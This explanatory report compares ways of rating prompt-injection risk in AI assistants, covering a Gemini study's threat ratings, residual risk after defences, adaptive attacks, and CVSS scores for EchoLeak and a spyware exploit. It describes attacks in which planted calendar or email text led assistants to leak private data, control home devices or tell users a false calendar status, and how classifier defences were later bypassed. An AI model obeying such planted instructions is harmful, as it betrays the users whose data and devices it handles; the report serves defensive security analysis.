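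JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, reports on a review that found 30 papers recommending and demonstrating risk matrices, after the reviewers removed older papers and repeated examples. The known flaws it discusses include centring bias, the tendency of raters to avoid the ends of a scale. This bias doesn't seem to have affected the Gemini study's practicality ratings, since 13 of them are in the top band.

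The study also avoids most of the ranking errors Cox described, but only because its practicality scores barely vary. A matrix is most likely to put two threats in the wrong order when one is easier and the other is more harmful. This never happens among the 13 threats with identical practicality scores, so their order is as reliable as their impact ratings. The exception is phishing, which the matrix ranks level with the theft of meeting details. That theft does less harm but doesn't require the user to type in a password. Nobody measured how many users would type one in, and if very few would, phishing probably belongs lower.

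This defence covers only what the study rates, and the study doesn't rate how often attacks succeed. If the window attack worked once in a hundred attempts and the spam worked almost every time, ranking the attacks by expected harm could give a different order from the published one.

### The case for using one anyway

The main argument for a matrix is that the alternatives are often worse in practice. A fully quantitative assessment would require estimates of how many people send malicious invitations, how often the assistant obeys them, and how much a stolen email harms its owner. The researchers could have measured the second but not the first, and the third varies from one email to the next. Multiplying the three estimates would give a number that looks precise but has little evidence to support it.

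*MATRA* (2026), a risk assessment framework for AI agents, uses structured scales to turn expert judgement into comparable ratings that decision-makers can understand. It also allows fully quantitative assessments for anyone who has the data.

Splitting risk into parts can also make judgements more consistent. Raters find it hard to judge a threat's overall risk directly, and they agree more when they rate its probability and severity separately. A matrix requires this separation, even if it then combines the two ratings crudely.

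It also makes disagreements easier to locate. The researchers published a rating for every factor and every kind of harm, so a sceptic can change the safety rating for the lights from moderate to minor and see that the risk drops to medium. The recalculations above are possible only because these ratings are public. Cox wanted analysts to use risk matrices "only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". The Gemini study meets this condition for most of its impact ratings, but not for the lights, the boiler or the file download.

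Analysts can reduce some of the other problems by giving the labels numerical meanings. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, has used likelihood categories with fixed ranges of probability, each five times as high as the one below. An assistant's developer could run each attack many times to measure its success rate, and define similar ranges for that rate. The developer still wouldn't know how often attackers try each attack, but could distinguish one that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails.

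### Would other analysts agree?

The recalculations show what would happen if analysts disagreed, but not how often they do. Evidence from the car industry suggests that disagreement is common. Grimm and colleagues reported inconsistent evaluations from several companies, and Greiner and colleagues found the same problem with attack-potential ratings. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that the window of opportunity does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. Kamtam and colleagues estimate this factor by simulation instead of asking experts.

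Breier and Hou's own risk values range from 1 to 4 because they changed their assumptions about the attacker. The range shows how far two analysts could differ without either making a mistake, but not how far analysts differ when they start from the same assumptions.

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that six of the seven steps in the automotive procedure depend on expert opinion. They also mention a workshop on assessing safety hazards in cars, where Khastgir and colleagues found that the experts' experience and cultural biases influenced the results. That workshop dealt with accidental dangers, but there is little reason to think deliberate attacks are easier to rate.

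They respond by rating the assessment itself. Experts score four things from 0 to 1: how certain they are, whether several groups did the analysis, whether they used measurable metrics or automated tools, and how impartial they are. The mean of the four scores is an "objectivity index", which becomes a third axis next to impact and feasibility. In a trial on a self-driving vehicle, the experts gave themselves 1 for peer review because several people had taken part, but only 0.5 for impartiality because they worked for vehicle manufacturers.

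The index gives useful information, such as whether only one team did the rating. But the experts judge their own objectivity, so an overconfident expert will get a better score. The index also doesn't measure disagreement. Two groups could both report high certainty while giving the same attack opposite ratings.

Benyahya and colleagues recommend prioritizing attacks with high impact, high feasibility and a high objectivity index. This seems wrong for new kinds of attack. Experts are usually less certain about an attack that few people have studied, and it may have no automated tools yet, so its index would be low. Prompt injection against assistants was in roughly this position before researchers demonstrated it on real products. A low index would be more useful as a reason to run tests or ask a second team than as a reason to deal with the attack later.

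By these criteria, the Gemini study would score well on certainty for the attacks it demonstrated and poorly on peer review, because one team found the attacks, designed the scales and assigned the ratings. The researchers also wanted to show that others had underestimated the risk, which could have influenced borderline decisions. The study doesn't report whether the three of them rated the threats independently or how often they disagreed.

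A fairly easy way to find out would be to have several analysts who had no part in the study each rate the 14 threats alone, using the definitions and the attack descriptions. They would probably agree about the equipment an attacker needs, which is a laptop and an email address. The ratings for toxic content, the boiler, the lights and the user's location would be the most informative, because all four threats have a moderate impact and are exactly on the boundary between medium and high. If the analysts disagreed about only these four, the share of threats rated high or above could be anywhere from 43% to 71%.

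## Re-rating after defences: how residual risk is estimated

Once a carmaker has chosen how to treat a risk, its analysts can rate the threat again as if the treatment were in place. The level that remains is the residual risk. Nassi and colleagues do this for an assistant with five defences, and all 14 threats fall to medium risk or lower.

The residual risk ratings are based on an estimate of what an attacker would need to get past the defences, not on attacks against an assistant that had them. Other researchers have since attacked defended assistants, including Gemini, so there is now some evidence to check the estimate against.

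### How the five defences interrupt an attack

Context isolation prevents each agent from seeing what the other agents have read. An agent sends only its output to the orchestrator. If the calendar agent reads a planted event title, the home-control agent should never see it.

Preventing tool chaining limits how much the assistant can do in a single response. Only the orchestrator may launch an agent, and the user must confirm any tool an agent uses after its first. A calendar agent that had just listed the week's events couldn't then delete one without the user's confirmation.

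Input and output validation applies fixed rules to the text that enters and leaves an agent. One rule checks for offensive words and would catch the abusive message in the toxic-content demonstration. Another looks for the @ sign, which several of the planted titles included to call up an agent. Nassi and colleagues prefer fixed rules to a trained classifier because fixed rules are harder to fool with clever wording.

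The term "control flow integrity" comes from conventional software security, where it means keeping a program on the paths its developers intended. In an assistant, it means asking the user before doing anything that involves data from outside. For example, after reading an invitation, the assistant couldn't open the windows or write to its saved memory without asking the user first.

A/B testing means generating the response twice, once with the outside data and once without it. If the assistant tries to open the windows only when the invitation is included, the invitation is probably the cause, and the assistant asks the user to confirm. But many harmless requests also give different results without the data. A user who asks the assistant to accept whatever time a colleague has suggested would also have to confirm.

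| Class of attack | Defences the study counts against it |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Validation, A/B testing, chaining prevention |
| Long-term memory poisoning | A/B testing, control flow integrity, chaining prevention |
| Tool misuse | Chaining prevention |
| Automatic agent invocation | All five |
| Automatic app invocation | All five |

Some of these defences would do less than the table suggests. Google's assistants already had context isolation and the rule about launching agents, and the delayed attacks got past both. The rule about further tools applies within one response, but the demonstration that deleted an event waited for the user's next message. Read literally, the rule wouldn't have stopped that attack, and the rule is the only defence counted against tool misuse. The check for the @ sign would also have missed the published invitation titles that launched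 Zoom and opened a web page, since neither title contains an @ sign.

Control flow integrity and A/B testing don't depend on how the planted text is worded or which agent reads it. They should work across several messages as long as the assistant tracks which outside text is still in the conversation. These two defences would probably provide most of the protection against the worst threats.

### Countdowns, undo buttons and user settings

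Nassi and colleagues also recommend measures that they leave out of the re-rating. The assistant could show a countdown with a cancel button before it acts, or tell the user what it has done and offer to reverse it. Users could also switch off agents they don't need.

They exclude the countdown because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, and undo buttons because these only help after the attack has happened. They also exclude user settings because they think a developer should make a feature safe to use instead of expecting people, most of whom aren't security experts, to disable it.

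It also makes sense to leave out undo buttons because they reduce the harm an attack does, so they belong in the impact rating. They can't recall data that has already reached the attacker.

The objection to countdowns is harder to apply consistently, because three of the five defences the study does count end with a question to the user. The two still differ when the user is out of the room, since an unanswered question stops the action while a countdown lets it go ahead. But people who see such questions every day may stop reading them, and a confirmation only protects someone who understands what they are approving.

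### From 15 points to 7

Nassi and colleagues judge that an attacker would need PhD-level AI skills (1) and a cluster of graphics processors (1) to get past the combined defences. The attacker would also need detailed knowledge of how the defences work (0) and several months of preparation (0). The window of opportunity stays unlimited (3), and the attack still relies on an ordinary request from the user (2):

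$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} = \frac{7}{6} \approx 1.17$$

After the defences, the likelihood rating falls three levels, from very likely to unlikely. The impact ratings don't change. The six threats with severe or critical impact become medium risks, the four with moderate impact become low, and the other four become very low.

The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so the highest total that fits is 7. One more point gives 8/6, or about 1.33, which is moderately likely and returns the six worst threats to high. That would happen if the attacker needed three weeks instead of several months, one graphics processor instead of a cluster, or a bachelor's degree instead of a doctorate.

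| Total | Mean | Practicality | High or above | Medium | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.17 | Unlikely | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.33 | Moderately likely | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 | 1.83 | Likely | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The re-rating gives every class the same score, so phishing's score for user interaction rises from 0 to 2. If phishing kept its 0, its total would be 5, and one extra point would leave it at medium. Only five threats would then return to high.

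The published score may also be too high. A confirmation question adds a step that the user has to agree to, yet the interaction score stays at 2. Lowering it to 1 would reduce the total to 6, and a one-point mistake elsewhere would no longer matter.

The automotive standard's points are less sensitive to a change in one factor. If the preparation takes up to six months and the cluster counts as specialised equipment, the same attacker scores 38, far into the very low band. Making any single factor one level easier leaves at least 25 points, which is still in that band.

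But a stable total is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The researchers assume, without testing, that attackers need expertise, expensive equipment and inside knowledge, the same three requirements they accuse companies of overestimating.

Residual risk is harder to estimate for a language model at the scale of Gemini than for a car with authenticated brake messages. Engineers can calculate how much computing power it would take to forge a brake message, but nobody can do this for attacks on a model that large. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

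### What Google changed

Google's statement in the Gemini study describes three main changes. The assistants now ask for confirmation before risky operations that involve the user's Workspace data (email, calendar and files), other apps or devices. They detect suspicious links more reliably, and a classifier filters out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the researchers' prompts and scenarios, along with many variations, and found the defences robust against the reported attacks. The statement gives no success rates.

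Google's security blog (2025) also describes notifications that tell users when a defence has stopped something. For example, if a file contains malicious instructions, Gemini can withhold the summary and show a yellow banner that links to a help page.

Google's defences differ from the set that Nassi and colleagues rated. Google's confirmations resemble control flow integrity, but its classifier is a trained model, whereas Nassi and colleagues recommend fixed rules. Google doesn't mention A/B testing, and its link checks aren't among the study's five defences. The residual risk levels therefore describe a hypothetical assistant. This is easy to miss because the study's abstract presents the re-rating as a response to "deployed mitigations".

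### Gemini attacked again

Or Yair tested Google's new defences with a follow-up attack through app notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the old technique of delaying an action until the user's next reply failed in every attempt. Yair then found a new technique that restored almost all the earlier outcomes, including opening windows, streaming video and phishing. SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google had sent the researchers its statement about the new defences. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved classifier stopped the attacks.

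Yair worked out how the defences behaved by trial and error, from outside the company, and the account mentions no special equipment. SafeBreach doesn't report how long this took. Suppose the attack nevertheless required PhD-level skill and several months, and that knowing how to message the victim counts the same as knowing an email address:

$$\frac{3+1+3+2+0+2}{6} = \frac{11}{6} \approx 1.83$$

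With a likelihood rating of "likely", opened windows and video streaming would be very high risks, and toxic content, the boiler, the lights and the user's location would be high risks. Phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction, would be moderately likely and also a high risk. Seven threats would therefore be rated high or above, compared with none in the study's residual rating.

Google's defences stopped the old prompts from working, and SafeBreach's list of restored outcomes doesn't include the theft of emails or meeting titles. The original thefts sent the data out through a web address, so the stricter link checks may explain why they aren't on the list.

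Another route to the same kind of data appeared in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the security company Miggo planted instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) reports that Gemini told the user a time slot was free while writing a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event. The attacker could read that event in many companies' calendars.

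In TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026), Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said this attack worked despite the defences Google had added after the Gemini study. Google uses a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed the planted instructions because they looked harmless. Google has since mitigated this attack too.

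In the study's scheme, Miggo's attack is tool misuse, because the calendar agent read the planted text and the assistant then used a calendar tool. The only threat the study lists in that class is deleting or adding events, which has a minor impact and a very low residual risk. Leaking meeting details, however, has a severe impact. Even with a correct practicality score, the residual rating would have missed this risk, because it covers only the listed outcomes.

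In both attacks, professional security researchers beat the defences without inside knowledge, but an ordinary burglar or jealous spouse might not have managed it.

### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and keeps changing the attack. A residual rating should reflect adaptive testing, since a real attacker who fails once can try something else.

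Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran both kinds on Gemini models. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation, and planted text is meant to make the model copy the user's passport number from the conversation into the shared event. In every scenario, at least one of three automated methods found a text that worked in more than 70% of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

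Shi and colleagues then tried the three methods against eight defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one. They suspect that it sometimes did worse because the defended model gave the software too little feedback to improve on, so a worse result doesn't mean the model was safe. They tested the model without the extra protections in Google's products, so these rates don't apply to the assistant people use. Still, the low cost makes it doubtful that an attacker needs a cluster of graphics processors.

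*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a larger test by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found worse results for defences. It covered 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts with which users get round a model's own safety rules). In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

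Four of the defences in that test were classifiers that screen text for injections, like the one Google added. Three of them, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence, MELON, resembles A/B testing. It runs the model a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. Even attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

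The study's version of A/B testing might resist attacks better than MELON because one of its two runs contains no outside data, so the attacker can't influence that run. No one seems to have tested it on a live assistant, and its false alarms could make it annoying to use.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much work it took. A 95% success rate therefore can't be converted into a practicality score. But they also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. An attacker can rent a cluster for a day, so the study's score of 1 for equipment may overstate how hard the equipment is to get.

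Later tests also found that attacks succeed more often when they adapt to the defence, though the effect was smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest attack on each defence for one small open model succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that were known to be vulnerable.

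Some defences have withstood adaptive attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low attack success rates even after an automated attacker had adapted to the defence, although the developers ran this test themselves and used only one attack method. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

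Filtering is easier when the developer knows which secrets to look for. But an assistant often has to share private data, such as when a user asks it to email their flight details to someone. The result is still a reason to enforce confirmations and tool limits in program code, where planted text can't override them. It also suggests that a residual rating should distinguish these defences from those that depend on a model's judgement.

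Adaptive testing is still far from routine. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) describes it as limited in scope for web-browsing agents.

### Success rates in system cards

AI companies now publish some measured rates themselves, in the system cards that accompany new models. These results are for Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

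| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
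| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

The attack success rates VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the model works and how often the attacker tries. The attempts were far from independent. If they had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given an 86% chance of success after ten attempts, but the measured rate was still below 79% after 200. Apparently, nearly all attacks failed in some scenarios, while in others they succeeded quickly.

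The newer models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on a test by the security company Gray Swan was less than half that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the areas of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to how the best current models will perform.

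Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample. It could be higher for attacks unlike those in the test.

OpenAI's figures come from an August 2026 update. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% when the attacker was the user. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files succeeded roughly 75 times as often. According to the article, these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product. The companies' tests also differ too much to rank the models, and none covers Gemini.

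### Putting measured rates into the rating

Adding a measured success rate to the practicality score as a seventh factor would hide most of its effect, because the score is an average. The usual Gemini attack has 15 points from six factors. If a defence made it fail every time and the new factor scored 0, the mean would be 15/7, or about 2.14, and the attack would still be rated likely.

A cap on the practicality label would work better. The analyst would rate effort as before, then limit the label if the attack rarely succeeds within the number of attempts the attacker could realistically make. For instance, a success rate below 1% might limit the label to "unlikely". The threshold would be a matter of judgement, but other people could see and dispute it.

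The analyst would also have to decide whose risk the rating describes. At Opus 5's 2% rate after 15 attempts, an attacker who targets 50 employees has about a 64% chance of succeeding against at least one, if the risks are independent. So the same assistant could reasonably get a low practicality rating for a private user and a high one for the user's employer.

Tests can also replace some of the guesses about effort. Shi and colleagues recorded how many queries each attack needed, and a tester could record working hours, computing costs and what the attackers knew about the defences. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort required. For example, if someone with a laptop breaks the defence in a week, analysts can no longer assume that an attack needs a computing cluster and several months.

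Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of this evidence depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. In their study, an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A residual rating based only on automated tests would have been too optimistic for nearly a third of those cases.

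Without such tests, a residual rating depends on the assumption that the defences work as intended. The Gemini study supports the claim that no listed threat would exceed medium risk if attackers facing the five defences really needed a doctorate, a cluster, inside knowledge and several months. This is useful for deciding which defences to build, but users can't tell from it how safe the finished product is.

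Even a tested rating can soon go out of date. By the scores above, the risk of opened windows was very high when SafeBreach reported its bypass in August 2025. It had presumably fallen again by mid-November, when Google confirmed the fix, although the user would have noticed no difference in the assistant.

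## Comparing prompt injection with conventional software vulnerabilities

When a company gives its staff an AI assistant, its security team has to decide whether to address a prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in a calendar invitation, before a flaw in ordinary software, such as a web server. Most teams already rank ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), so the obvious approach is to score prompt injection the same way and compare the scores.

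The scores are easy to calculate, but for an assistant they depend on a few choices that experts make differently. They can also rank two attacks in the opposite order from a TARA.

### From eight metrics to a score

An analyst who uses CVSS picks a value for each of eight base metrics, and a formula turns the values into a score from 0 to 10. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, list the weights for version 3.1:

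| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68), high 0.27 (0.50) |
| User interaction | Whether anyone except the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
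| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The weights in brackets apply when the scope is changed. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula. The first four metrics produce an exploitability value:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

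The three kinds of loss combine into a single damage value:

$$D = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

If the scope is unchanged, the score is

$$6.42D + E$$

and if it is changed, the score is

$$1.08 \times \left[7.52(D-0.029) - 3.25(D-0.02)^{15} + E\right]$$

The analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw that does no damage scores 0. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

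The formula gives damage more weight than ease of attack. Exploitability can add at most 3.9 points, while damage can add 5.9 even if the scope is unchanged. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control therefore scores 6.0 even if the attack requires physical access, administrator privileges, special conditions and the victim's help. The formula also reduces exploitability by about 27% for any attack that needs user interaction, whether the required action is one the victim takes every day or once a year.

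### Severity is not risk

A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* against using the score alone to assess risk. The base metrics cover only properties that stay the same over time and for every user. Optional metrics cover factors that vary, such as whether working attack code exists, whether a fix is available and how much an organisation depends on the data.

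FIRST emphasised this in version 3.1 because of concerns that people were using base scores where they needed a full risk assessment. Some rules encourage this use of base scores. For example, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability that scores 4.0 or more.

CVSS also treats the attacker's effort differently from a TARA. CVSS analysts must assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses in detail, so the effort of finding the flaw doesn't affect the score. No base metric records how long an attack takes to prepare or what equipment it needs. The Gemini study's practicality score includes knowledge of the target, preparation time and equipment among its six factors.

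FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) suits assistants better in several ways, including by splitting required user interaction into passive and active. Passive interaction includes using a website that an attacker has altered, and asking an assistant about the week's meetings seems similar. Active interaction includes accepting a security warning, so if a confirmation prompt is added and the attack can still succeed, its rating moves from passive to active.

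Version 4.0 also adds a metric called "attack requirements". It covers runtime conditions that can make an attack succeed only some of the time, as many prompt injections do. But the metric has only two values, none and present, so it can't show how often an attack works. Scales built for AI systems, such as AIVSS, are meant to represent this unpredictability.

CVSS 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. The second rating can include human safety. An analyst could therefore record an opened window as harm outside the assistant. FIRST also wants published scores to be labeled with the metric groups used, such as "CVSS-B" for base metrics alone.

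The published scores for the best-known prompt injection in a workplace assistant use version 3.1, so the calculations below do too.

### EchoLeak: one flaw, two scores

EchoLeak is a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and the instructions could make it leak data from them. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws.

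GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records two CVSS assessments, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
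| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

The first four values are identical, so both assessments have the same exploitability:

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.887$$

NVD counts only the loss of confidentiality. Its damage value is 0.56, and its score is

$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 3.887 \approx 7.482$$

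which rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft adds a small loss of integrity, which raises the damage value to

$$D = 1 - 0.44 \times 0.78 \approx 0.657$$

With a changed scope, the damage part of the formula comes to about 4.717, and the score is

$$1.08 \times (4.717 + 3.887) \approx 9.292$$

which rounds up to 9.3.

Changing only the scope in NVD's assessment raises the score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity rating raises it to 8.2. Scope therefore accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for the other 0.7.

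Both positions are reasonable. Microsoft can argue that the planted text altered Copilot's output, which is a loss of integrity, and that the leaked data belonged to other services. NVD can argue that the catalogue entry describes only Copilot disclosing information. They disagree about where the boundary of an assistant lies, because an assistant's purpose is to work with data from other products.

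Microsoft and NVD both rate EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, which is more doubtful because nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question. FIRST's definition in CVSS version 4.0 depends on whether the flaw can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker", and by that test EchoLeak does need a user. Setting the metric to "required" would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, which would change their ratings from critical to high and from high to medium, respectively.

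An analyst could rate user interaction as "none" because the employee doesn't have to open the email, click a link or do anything unusual. Nassi and colleagues faced the same problem with their own attacks and called them "1/2-click". CVSS version 3.1 has no value between "none" and "required", so an analyst has to choose one.

Microsoft also filled in the optional metrics that change over time, recording that nobody had shown working attack code, that an official fix existed and that the report was confirmed. The standard weights for these values lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but most people who quote the score give only the 9.3.

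### What the US government recorded

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. It used Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. A software supplier answers a few questions about the flaw to reach one of four priorities, from "defer" to "immediate". Organisations that install the software use a different tree because they face a different decision.

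According to GCVE, CISA recorded exploitation as "none", meaning it knew of no attacks or public attack code. It recorded the attack as automatable and its technical impact as "total", the higher of two possible ratings. The record doesn't include a final priority.

The SSVC rating of "total" and Microsoft's ratings of low for integrity and none for availability can both be right, because SSVC also uses "total" when an attacker can obtain all the information on a system. A team that compared only the labels could easily think the two assessments conflict.

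The exploitation answer is the most useful addition, because neither a CVSS base score nor a practicality score shows whether anyone is using an attack. The same record contains an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, the estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. This figure is hard to interpret, because Microsoft had reported an official fix and customers have no old copies of Copilot on their own servers for attackers to target.

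### Scoring the Gemini email theft

The Gemini study didn't give its attacks CVSS scores, but its email theft attack is similar enough to EchoLeak to be scored the same way. The attacker sends an email over the internet, needs no account on the victim's systems and faces no special obstacle. The victim has to ask about recent emails and then thank the assistant. The attacker obtains private emails but doesn't change or block anything.

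With interaction required, exploitability drops to about 2.835. If the scope is unchanged, the score is

$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 2.835 \approx 6.430$$

which rounds up to 6.5, a medium severity. If the scope is changed, because the assistant opens a browser and hands it the data, the score is 7.4, which is high. The same theft has a critical risk in the Gemini study's TARA.

Other analysts could defend other scores:

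| Assumptions | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality low, interaction required, scope unchanged | 4.3, medium |
| Confidentiality high, interaction required, scope unchanged | 6.5, medium |
| Confidentiality high, interaction required, scope changed | 7.4, high |
| NVD's values for EchoLeak | 7.5, high |
| Microsoft's values for EchoLeak | 9.3, critical |

The top row counts only what the researchers obtained, a single subject line. FIRST tells analysts to limit the damage they rate to an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. A high rating seems fair because an attacker who can take one subject line can probably take more, though the demonstration doesn't prove this.

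The bottom row is the most awkward for using CVSS as a common measure. The email theft and EchoLeak both start with a planted email and wait for a user's question. If a team scores the Gemini attack strictly and uses Microsoft's published score for EchoLeak, the two scores will differ by 2.8 points only because people filled in the form differently.

### A spyware exploit on both scales

One conventional exploit to compare with prompt injection is FORCEDENTRY, which the Israeli company NSO Group used to install its Pegasus spyware on iPhones. The attacker sent a malicious file through iMessage, and the phone processed it without the owner doing anything. During processing, a number too large for the space reserved for it corrupted the phone's memory and let the attacker run code. Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-30860, in September 2021.

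NVD scores this flaw at 7.8, rating the attack vector as local, user interaction as required, and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The local rating follows FIRST's guidance, even though the attack arrives from another country. A flaw in how software reads documents usually counts as local, however the document is delivered, because the attacker could also have used a USB stick. The user interaction rating fits an attack in which someone opens a malicious PDF, but not the iMessage attack, which needs no interaction. With a network vector and no user interaction, the score would be 9.8.

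So a spyware attack that needed no user counts as needing one, while EchoLeak, which did need a user, counts as needing none.

The exploit's impact rating in a TARA is critical because spyware on a phone can read emails and record the owner in real time. Its practicality depends on who the attacker is. The table below applies the Gemini study's six factors to the team that develops the exploit and to a customer who has bought it. For scoring, a phone number is equivalent to an email address, and knowledge of the phone's software is equivalent to knowledge of how the assistant works.

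| Factor | Gemini email theft | Team that develops the exploit | Customer who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Elapsed time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| User interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.17 |
| Practicality | Very likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Risk | Critical | Medium | Very high |

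CVSS rates the spyware exploit (7.8) above the email theft (6.5 or 7.4), but the TARA rates the email theft higher for both kinds of attacker.

CVSS raises the exploit's score for taking over the whole phone, but it doesn't account for the email theft needing only a laptop and an afternoon. In the TARA, both attacks reach the top impact level through privacy alone, so the exploit's extra damage adds nothing and the ranking depends on effort.

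The reversal is less firm than it looks, though. If the email theft were given the values Microsoft assigned to EchoLeak, its CVSS score would be 9.3, already higher than the exploit's published score. The exploit's risk rating could also rise. If someone published working attack code that ran on a laptop, the customer's equipment score against a phone without the fix would rise from 0 to 3, and the mean would rise to 2.67. The exploit would then be rated very likely and its risk critical, the same as for the email theft.

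SSVC would produce a different result again. NSO's customers used FORCEDENTRY against real people before Apple fixed it, so its exploitation value at the time would have been "active". CISA recorded "none" for EchoLeak. A team that prioritizes flaws attackers are already using would have dealt with FORCEDENTRY first.

### Why the scales disagree

Unlike CVSS, which describes a defect, a TARA describes a threat to someone. The weakness behind the Gemini study's calendar attacks could reasonably be a single entry with one score in a vulnerability database, but it appears in the TARA as about a dozen threats with risk levels from medium to critical.

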